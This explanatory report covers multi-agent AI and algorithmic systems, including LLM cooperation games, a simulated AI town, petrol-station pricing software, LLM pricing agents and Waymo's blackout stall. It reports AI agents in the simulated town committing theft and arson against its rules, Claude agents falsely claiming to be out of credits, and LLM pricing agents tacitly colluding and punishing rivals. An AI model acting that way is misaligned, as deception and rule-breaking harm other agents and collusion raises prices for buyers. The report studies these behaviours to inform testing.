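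In another version of the game, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude agents did so in 0.06% of encounters, and their populations tended to end up richer. Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. A rule that supports cooperation among copies of one model can therefore harm a population of another.

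Selection may not have caused the changes. New agents may write more generous strategies than the ones they read, regardless of which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the original design cannot rule this out, and its market experiment includes a comparison group without selection.

### A lake that five copies can empty

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program then carries out all the choices at once and publishes them, and the agents discuss what happened. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river,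 use the same arithmetic.

A full lake can supply 10 tons per agent every month. If each agent takes 11 tons instead, the stock at the start of the first four months is 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the fourth catch empties the lake. The early signs are mild, since the lake is still 90% full after one month.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times per scenario. Groups of GPT-4o agents made the stock last the full year in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4-turbo in six. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did, and most of those exhausted the stock almost immediately.

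The team also asked single agents, with no group to talk to, how much they would harvest. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. If agents had chosen that badly every month in a group, the stock could hardly have lasted a year, so the test underestimated how sustainably the best models would harvest in a group. The discussions seem to explain much of the difference, because agents overused the stock about 22% more when the team removed the discussions.

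Yet differences in the models' scores on the same test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long their groups kept the stock alive. Because so many models failed immediately, this close fit depends heavily on the few that did not. Still, testing one agent can help predict which model will do better in a group, even when it poorly predicts how well that model will do.

Groups also survived four months longer on average when one sentence added to the prompt stated how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. In Ezaki and colleagues' road game, by contrast, a sentence about what others might do made the agents crowd onto one road. The results may differ because the fishers should all do the same thing, whereas the drivers need to split up.

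### Newer models and mixed groups at the lake

Piatti and colleagues also tested a simple mixture, in which four GPT-4o agents shared the stock for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from eight to five out of 15, which could be chance, but the average total catch per agent almost halved, from 66 to 35 units. In one run that went well, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

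*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the original study with newer models. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly. When the two were combined in groups of five, with either one or three GPT-4o-mini agents, the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave similarly. This is the usual problem with mixed-population tests, because GPT-4o-mini would look better among agents that restrain it than among its own copies. The new experiments were run only five times per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

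In 2024, the models that succeeded were among the most capable, which suggested that the problem might disappear as models improved. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

### How many aggressive agents it takes

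Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, varied the share of aggressive agents directly. They asked a model to describe aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain language, then had GPT-4o turn the descriptions into code. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds. In each round, the two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

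The team then simulated populations of 12 agents. After each agent has played every other agent, the program copies one agent, favouring high scorers, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to the scores, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

When GPT-4o wrote the strategies, aggressive agents that started as 4 of the 12 took over in 14% of runs, well below the 33% expected by chance. When they started as 8 of the 12, they took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly the 67% expected. The break-even share of aggressive agents was therefore about two thirds.

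The published scores explain this figure. In a direct match, an aggressive agent beats a cooperative one by 2.09 points per round to 1.55, so a tester who ranked agents by their wins would prefer it. But two cooperative agents earn 3.00 each, while two aggressive ones earn only 1.81. The average scores therefore depend on the mix:

| Aggressive agents among 12 | Average score of an aggressive agent | Average score of a cooperative agent |
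|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.68 |

The rest of the population in this table is half cooperative and half neutral. In a very large population with the same scores, the break-even share would be about 76%. Cooperative agents do worse in a group of 12 because an agent can't play against itself, so each has one fewer cooperative partner.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The next table gives the percentage of runs with the basic prompt in which aggressive agents took over. In the last column, each action had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake.

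| Model that wrote the strategies | Start: 4 of 12 aggressive | Start: 8 of 12 aggressive | Start: 8 of 12, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 study) | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 study) | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 67% | 67% |

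When no mistakes occur, the newer models resist an aggressive majority much better. Their scores no longer have a break-even share, because a cooperative agent now earns more than an aggressive one even against aggressive opponents. The remaining takeovers come from chance, which matters a good deal in a group of 12 agents.

Mistakes remove most of this advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes help hide aggression, since an agent can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. A tester who ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a balanced population without mistakes would see aggression win 2% of the time, but it wins 60% of the time in a mostly aggressive population that makes mistakes.

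The prompt also matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, then without mistakes, takeovers from an aggressive majority rose from 12% to 59%. Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of strategies per model and prompt, so another set might give different figures. Provider rankings also seem unstable. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

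### From groups of four to groups of 64

An agent in a large anonymous group can punish an exploiter only by punishing everyone at once, whereas in a two-player game it can retaliate directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of 4 to 256 agents in which each agent sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies, following either collective or selfish instructions. The team measured welfare from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

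In the first of three games, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which the program doubles and divides equally among everyone. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. When Claude or GPT wrote the strategies, welfare collapsed when the share of agents with collective instructions fell to around 40%. A tester who tried only mixtures with a much higher share would have seen little sign of the collapse. With Gemini's strategies, welfare stayed fairly high even when every agent had selfish instructions.

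Gemini did much worse in a game about a shared stock. In groups of four, its welfare was good at every mix of instructions. In groups of 64, welfare reached only 50% even when all agents had collective instructions. A model could pass a test with about as many agents as GovSim uses and still fail in a larger group. Claude and GPT achieved high welfare at every group size when all agents had collective instructions.

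The team also simulated 512 users who could switch to the model and instruction of someone whose agent earned more. The users' agents played in groups of either 4 or 64:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled contributions | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Contributions with a threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
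| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups probably protect cooperation because some of them contain only cooperative agents, which do well enough that other users copy their instructions. If half of all users choose collective instructions, one in 16 groups of four will contain only their agents, but a group of 64 almost never will. The simulation assumes that users copy whichever instructions do best and consider nothing else, so it indicates which way users are pushed but doesn't forecast what they will do.

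### When copies need to do different things

In the threshold game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. Everyone then receives two units, and those who did not contribute also keep one unit of their own. The group earns most when exactly half contribute. As in the two-road example, identical agents with identical information have no obvious way to decide who should do what.

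Groups in which all agents had collective instructions contributed too much, and groups did best when only about half of the agents had such instructions. The loss from contributing too much is fairly small, since a group in which everyone contributes earns 2 units per agent instead of the possible 2.5. The loss is much larger if nobody contributes, because each agent then earns only 1 unit, which corresponds to a welfare of 24% in a group of 64. The simulated users ended up at almost the same level.

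Copies can divide into contributors and non-contributors by choosing at random, but they need a margin of safety. If each of 64 agents contributes with a probability of 50%, the group misses the threshold in 45% of rounds. At 65%, it misses about one round in 250 but makes around ten unnecessary contributions per round. With 256 agents, a probability of 58% is enough for the same reliability, because random differences average out. A larger population is therefore easier to coordinate when its agents randomise independently.

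Crowding has already caused trouble outside simulations. Willis and colleagues cite web crawlers that collected training data for language models from small code-hosting sites and together sent so many requests that some sites went down, although nobody intended an attack.

### A peaceful population that turned out worse in a mixture

A uniform population can also look safer than a mixed one. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town built by their company, Emergence AI, where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents must earn energy to survive, and they vote on proposals. They also have tools for punching, stealing and arson, although the town's rules forbid these acts. Four versions of the town each used a single model for all ten agents. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT agents.

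The company ran each town "several times" without giving the number, and it reports one run of each. It chose that run as representative and found the general pattern consistent across the others. The crime figures below come from the company's announcement, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
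| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The company wrote in the announcement that Claude agents in the mixed town "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". But according to the paper, the two Claude agents there committed only three violations in 8,168 actions, all three by the same agent. The paper's breakdown adds up to 237 violations in the mixed town, compared with 352 crimes in the announcement.

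If one Claude agent out of the 12 in the two towns was going to break the rules anyway, there was a one-in-six chance that it would be in the mixed town. That calculation treats the agents as independent, but agents in one town influence one another, so the comparison is even weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Repeated runs would help only if there were enough of them. Even if the company had run the Claude town three times without a crime, the true chance of a run with crimes could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

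In the same experiment, Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions among copies of themselves but in only 0.4% in the mixed town, a larger change in the opposite direction. If that difference is real, a mixed-population test would make Grok look about ten times safer than it is among its copies. But agents running the same model can differ by a similar factor within a single run, as three Gemini agents in the mixed town did, with rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%.

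The company confirmed 18 cases in which agents in the Claude town deceived others, more than in any other town. In nearly all of them, an agent claimed to have run out of credits when it still had some. The company confirmed no such deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed town, but at the same rate per agent they would have produced only about four cases.

Akkil told the magazine Shaastra that actions tend to spread. An agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and crimes spread in the same way. This would explain how a uniform test could miss trouble, since an agent in a town without thieves never has to respond to a theft. Its good record there is weak evidence of what it would do after being robbed. A tester could measure that response directly by repeatedly placing one agent among scripted thieves, and this would cost much less than running a whole town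 for 15 days.

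## Pricing software with one adopter and with all competitors adopting

The lakes and towns in the last section were simulations, but pricing software already sets prices in real shops and petrol stations. Sellers in the same local market often adopt it at different times, so researchers can compare markets where none, some or all of the sellers use it.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations have had to report every price change to a public office since 2013, so the team had detailed prices for the whole country, but it did not know which stations used the software because stations do not publish that.

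The team inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Two of its members, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a shorter article with the same title. The team tracked four habits: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to a competitor's change, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each habit, they used a statistical test to find the week with the clearest break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

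Stations also choose whether to adopt, and those that do may differ from the rest. A station with a good manager might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect earnings in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that the brand's headquarters was supporting the software, perhaps with subsidies, and headquarters is unlikely to base that decision on conditions at one station.

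Adopting pricing software raised a station's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted. In Assad and colleagues' January 2021 draft, the increase for two-station markets is nearly the same percentage, which amounts to 3.2 cents per litre, or about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

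The outcome Y(p) therefore stayed roughly flat while only some stations in a market used the software, and jumped when the last one adopted it. A tester who introduced the software at one station and measured margins there and at a nearby competitor would have found no harm.

The relevant adoption rate is the one among competing stations. If the 20% of stations that adopted had been scattered at random, both stations would have adopted in about 4% of two-station markets. Some small markets had already reached 100% adoption while the national rate was still low.

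### Why a quick reply discourages price cuts

A seller gains from a price cut only until competitors match it. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents a litre, so each earns €120 a day. One cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 600 litres a day in sales from the other, so it earns €160 a day. Once the other station matches the cut, each sells 1,000 litres a day again, but at a margin of 10 cents, and earns €100.

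The station that cuts its price first comes out €20 ahead if the competitor takes a day to respond and prices then stay low for another day. If the competitor responds within five minutes, the first station gains about 14 cents and then loses €20 for every day that prices stay low. After a few such losses, a manager or a program has good reason to stop cutting prices.

This would also explain why one adopter is not enough. A program that matches every price cut within minutes removes its human competitor's reason to cut. But the human responds slowly, so the program can still profit from cutting its own price.

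The petrol data fit this explanation. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted. That delay suggests that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable, although someone could also have set them to match cuts.

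Pricing software is relevant here because it shows that a harm can appear only when the share of agents is high. The harm in this case is high, steady prices, which are not an instability because nothing oscillates or grows from one participant to the next, as it does in a phantom jam. Fast reactions can have opposite effects in different markets. They contributed to the 2010 flash crash among trading programs, but they seem to keep prices steady among petrol stations.

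Pricing programs can raise prices without learning to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that simple programs that respond to competitors' prices can raise prices even when every firm is competing. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models two sellers who each commit to a program for a while, and finds that at least one of them earns close to a monopolist's profit or more in every equilibrium. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two programs that neither punish price cuts nor look beyond immediate profit. Their prices still rise to collusive levels from time to time, then fall back in a bout of price cutting, so software can make prices less steady as well as higher.

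These distinctions matter to a court, which usually looks for an agreement between firms, but less to a tester, because buyers pay more either way.

### How far to trust the petrol result

The weakest point in the evidence is that the team inferred which stations had adopted the software. They identified adopters partly by how fast they reacted to competitors, so the finding that adopters match price cuts quickly is partly a result of the method. But this cannot explain why adopters became quicker to follow cuts but not increases, or why margins rose only where every station had adopted. If the team misclassified stations at random, the errors would tend to make differences between markets look smaller rather than create them.

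The estimates changed between versions. The 2021 draft used three habits instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and found an average margin increase of 9%. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, cites a still earlier draft in which the increase was about 28% when both stations in a market adopted. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but every version reports that one adopter in a two-station market makes no difference.

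Another objection in the review is that the effects were statistically significant only with the instrumental variable. The team had expected a simple comparison to understate the effect. Still, the result depends on the assumption that brands changed nothing else that affects margins when they introduced the software. In the draft, the team checked this with a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, since most of the software runs in the cloud, and got similar, though somewhat larger, estimates.

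Higher margins could also have an innocent cause, such as software that better predicts demand or wholesale costs. Better predictions should also raise margins at stations with no local competitor, but margins there did not rise. In the 2021 draft, the highest prices at these stations fell slightly after adoption.

The data do not show whether competing stations used the same program, so a market where every station has pricing software may not be a strictly uniform population. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software, because the remedy depends on whether the problem comes from shared programs or from pricing programs in general.

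*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies batteries that sell electricity, whose owners can have the same software provider construct their bids. Bids from the same provider moved together more than bids from different providers. Where provider concentration was below 30%, the study found no sign that bids reflected other owners' profits, although its test was sensitive enough to detect this. Above 30%, it did. Above 70%, too few batteries with different owners remained to run the test, so the results don't cover a nearly uniform market. The average bid also varied more within a day in regions where a few providers dominated, so shared software may have made this market less steady too.

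### Laboratory markets with people and programs

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who uses a program, so nobody has to infer adoption. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, set up markets with two or three sellers and 60 simulated customers. In each round, every seller picks a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Each customer buys one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is at most 4, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers. The sellers have no costs, the competitive price is 1, and a monopolist would charge 4.

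The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A program keeps a table with one entry for each price it could charge after each possible combination of last round's prices. With two sellers the table has 216 entries (36 combinations times six prices). Each entry estimates the long-run profit from that choice, and after every round the program updates the entry it has just used:

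new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + 0.95 × best entry for the new situation)

The learning rate α, about 0.03 in the main simulations, controls how much one round can change an entry. Early in training the program often tries random prices, and later it almost always picks the price with the highest entry. The programs trained against one another in simulation. Werner then chose a successful one, held its pricing rule constant and had people compete against it in three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds.

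| Sellers | Share of programs | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 0% | 2.48 |
| 1 person, 1 program | 50% | 2.61 |
| 2 programs | 100% | 3.97 |
| 3 people | 0% | 1.86 |
| 2 people, 1 program | 33% | 1.32 |
| 1 person, 2 programs | 67% | 2.48 |
| 3 programs | 100% | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the results resemble those from the petrol stations. A pricing program makes no significant difference when only one seller uses it, but when both sellers use one, they charge almost the monopoly price.

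With three sellers, a mixed-population test would be misleading. A single program lowers the average price by 29%, so a tester might conclude that the software helps customers. Adding a second program then nearly doubles the price. This rise is clear, but the initial drop is uncertain because it rests on seven independent groups in each setting (p = 0.07).

Groups of three people also charged more with experience, averaging 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third. By then, their prices were no different from those of three programs. Comparing software only with inexperienced people would have exaggerated its effect.

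### The rule behind the prices

The program that people faced had learned to charge 4 if all sellers had charged 4 in the last round or all had charged 1, and to charge 1 otherwise. It therefore punished any departure from the high price but tried the high price again after one round in which everyone charged 1.

A person can cooperate with this rule by always charging 4, or exploit it by charging 1, waiting for the program to return to 4, undercutting it with a price of 3 and then going back to 1. Against one program, cooperation earns 120 per round, while exploitation alternates between 180 and 30, an average of 105. Against two programs, cooperation earns 80 per round, because three sellers share the customers, while exploitation alternates between 180 and 20, an average of 100. Adding a second copy of the program therefore changes a person's best reply from cooperation to exploitation.

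Many people did not find the best reply. Werner estimates that in the last game 61% of those facing one program always cooperated and 29% exploited it. Against two programs, 48% still cooperated, although exploiting them would have earned more.

When two people share a market with one program, they can get back to the high price only if both charge 4 in a round when the program also tries it. Most pairs did not manage this, and prices stayed close to 1.

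The 2.26 in the table is an average over 1,000 simulated markets in which three programs learned together, and few of those programs learned this rule. Three copies of the program that people faced would follow the rule and charge 4 in every round. If three shops bought the same finished program from one supplier, customers could therefore pay much more than the average in the table.

In *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2021), Normann and Sternberg got the opposite result with one program among three sellers. Sellers chose between a high and a low price. The program started high and then charged the high price with a probability equal to the share of its competitors who had just done so. By the third game, when people did not know whether a program was present, sellers chose the high price 51% of the time with the program and 22% without it. When people did know, the figures were 38% and 28%,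 which is not a significant difference. In the paper's June 2021 version, the program made no significant difference in markets with four sellers.

The opposite results may come from how the two programs respond when only one of their two competitors charges the high price. Normann and Sternberg's program still has a 50% chance of choosing the high price, while Werner's always punishes. If this is the explanation, even the direction of the effect when one firm in three uses the program depends on the response rule, and we can learn little about one pricing program by testing another.

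These markets are much simpler than real ones, and Q-learning does not always favour high prices. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that Q-learning programs tended to cooperate less than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, particularly when cooperation was risky. Werner's two-seller markets therefore don't show that programs generally collude more than people do. But the petrol stations show the same jump at full adoption in a real market, with commercially sold software.

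### Language models as sellers

Q-learning is also limited as a model of real pricing because, unlike language models, it needs a long training period before it is useful. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents set prices against each other in a simulated market. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit, and did not mention collusion or that its competitor was a computer program. The agents could not send each other messages.

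Prices quickly rose above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions, but how far they rose depended on a few lines. One version mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The other repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and with it the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would.

The agents' written reasoning often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, the team reset a run to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also rewarded and punished each other through their prices. When a rival set a low price, an agent lowered its own, then gradually raised it again over several periods. Something similar happened at the petrol stations, but these agents did it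 without any training on the market.

In the August 2026 version of the study, the main results also hold when the firms use different kinds of pricing agents and when the agents run on GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those first tested. Having firms buy their agents from different suppliers may therefore not be enough to prevent high prices, just as a line of different car models can still amplify a slowdown.

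The main experiments have no human sellers, so they show what happens at full adoption but don't compare it with lower adoption. A human seller might undercut the agent and start the price war it tries to avoid, or might learn to keep prices high along with it, and Werner's participants did both.

### Whether sellers would all adopt

A harm that appears only at full adoption matters less if the market never reaches full adoption. In Normann and Sternberg's markets, the seller using the program earned less than its competitors, although the program raised every seller's profits. Each firm would therefore prefer that another adopt it first. A company that tried such a program alone could reject it, even if all the sellers would profit from adopting it together.

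*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let people choose whether to delegate pricing to a program. In one setting, two sellers could each hand over their pricing completely. In another, they received the program's recommendations and could override them. Prices in both settings were lower than in markets with two human sellers, even though the program is more collusive than people when it plays against itself. Delegation rates ranged from 45% to 86%. If the two sellers in a market decided independently, both would have delegated in only 20% to 74% of cases, so many of the markets were probably mixed.

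Each seller in that experiment decided for one firm, but a petrol brand's headquarters can encourage hundreds of stations to adopt pricing software at once. A local market can then reach full adoption even if none of its station managers would have adopted first.

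## Robotaxis that stop for the same reason at the same time

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, can fail together if one event confuses many of them and they all depend on the same staff for help. They don't have to react to one another, as competing petrol stations do when they keep prices high. Waymo's robotaxis failed this way on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

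### One car at a dark signal

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that answers usually come promptly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

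The first signals failed around noon, and Waymo reports no notable trouble for several hours after that. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back. The filing does not include the number of requests at the peak.

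It does say that 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, about two per car. Some of those stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.

In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, at least three quarters of the crossings involved no long stop. So someone who followed one car through one dark junction would probably have seen it cross normally.

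### Ten answers a minute

Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 2, so each car waits a few seconds. Then the power fails, and 300 cars send a request within five minutes. The staff answer 50 of them in that time, which leaves 250 cars waiting, the last of them for about 25 minutes more.

The table assumes that the requests arrive evenly over the five minutes and that staff answer them in order:

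| Cars sending a request | Still waiting after five minutes | Longest wait | Waiting time of all cars together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | seconds | minutes |
| 60 | 10 | 1 minute | half an hour |
| 100 | 50 | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| 300 | 250 | 25 minutes | 63 hours |
| 600 | 550 | 55 minutes | 275 hours |

Doubling the fleet from 300 to 600 cars more than quadruples the total waiting time. If the company also doubles its staff, the longest wait returns to 25 minutes, so hiring in proportion to the fleet keeps the longest wait from growing but doesn't shorten it.

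In a power cut that lasts for hours, the cars keep meeting dark traffic signals. Suppose each car drives for 30 minutes between one answer and its next request. Staff who answer 10 requests a minute can keep up with up to 300 cars. With 200 cars the answers take seconds, so a company that had come through a blackout with that many would have had good reason to trust its system. But with 400 cars the wait settles at about 10 minutes, and with 600 at about 30.

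Two robotaxis at opposite ends of the city delay each other only because they are in the same queue for remote workers, unlike cars in a platoon, where a slowdown passes from one car to the next. Human drivers do not lengthen the queue, so the wait depends on the number of robotaxis per remote worker and hardly at all on the robotaxis' share of traffic. In March 2026, according to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars.

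In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answer their requests matters. If the front car in a row of five gets its answer last, the four behind it cannot move even after getting theirs. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting such requests are inadequate and can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would, though this was speculation about the San Francisco case.

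### Ambulances, buses and a telephone hotline

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. Between 2 p.m. and midnight the city received reports of 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars that blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

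An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call took 53 minutes. With many cars stopped at once, the people trying to clear the streets also had to wait, whereas a single stalled car would probably have been easy to report.

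City records also suggest that the trouble began earlier than Waymo's account implies. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo was blocking traffic, and they had to move it to let other units in. This may have been an isolated case, since the city gets a few such reports on a normal Saturday.

Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars still on the road had to go through the same dark junctions to park or return to their depots, which is probably why the suspension did not help immediately. Waymo told KQED that its staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had moved two. The city counts at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars.

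These figures could be too low or too high. City workers were too busy to record every incident, and the agency concedes that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most of those calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

### Human drivers in the same power cut

Human drivers had much the same instructions as the cars. The city reminded them to treat dark signals as four-way stops, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Videos show Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco intersections*. Traffic jammed anyway, and police had to direct it at some junctions. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, also testified that the streets went into gridlock "just as the city went dark",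 The Voice of San Francisco reports.

Human drivers each decided when to cross without waiting in a queue, so a hesitant driver at one junction did not delay anyone across town. Mission Local (2025) describes human drivers passing groups of two to five stalled Waymos. A resident told Fortune (2025) that an Uber driver had to swerve through five of them to reach the pickup point.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Gaslamp's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, said that drivers will go around one stalled Waymo, but that several in a row look dangerous, so people call the city instead. A mixed-population test in which only one car stalls can therefore make stalling seem harmless, because human drivers go around it.

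The city's filing has no matching count of junctions that human drivers blocked, so it cannot settle whether people or robotaxis coped better overall.

### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started.

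Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, the suspension came almost an hour after requests surged, so an earlier warning could have kept many cars out of the queue. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. If each car in the example sent a request every 60 minutes of driving instead of every 30, the same staff could keep up with 600 cars instead of 300.

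When the cars send fewer requests, people check fewer crossings. All the cars receive the same update, so if it contains a mistake about when to cross, they could all make that mistake in the next blackout.

Waymo told a hearing in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Since July 2026, California law has required operators to have a line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. To meet that limit during a blackout, a company needs enough staff on the line for its busiest hour.

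### Other triggers

A fix for dark traffic signals does not cover every event that can stop many cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some lost power, and some stood idle so long that tow trucks had to remove them. Many people nearby had lost mobile phone service. Koopman said that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once even if the cars were connected.

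On 18 November 2026 several Waymos stalled on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). This time the company had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Having fewer cars on the road limits the damage from any shared cause, including those nobody has thought of.

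### A stalled fleet in Wuhan

The largest known stall of 2026 happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March. At least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road, according to a police officer in a video cited in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that the company had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the stall may have affected only about a tenth of them.

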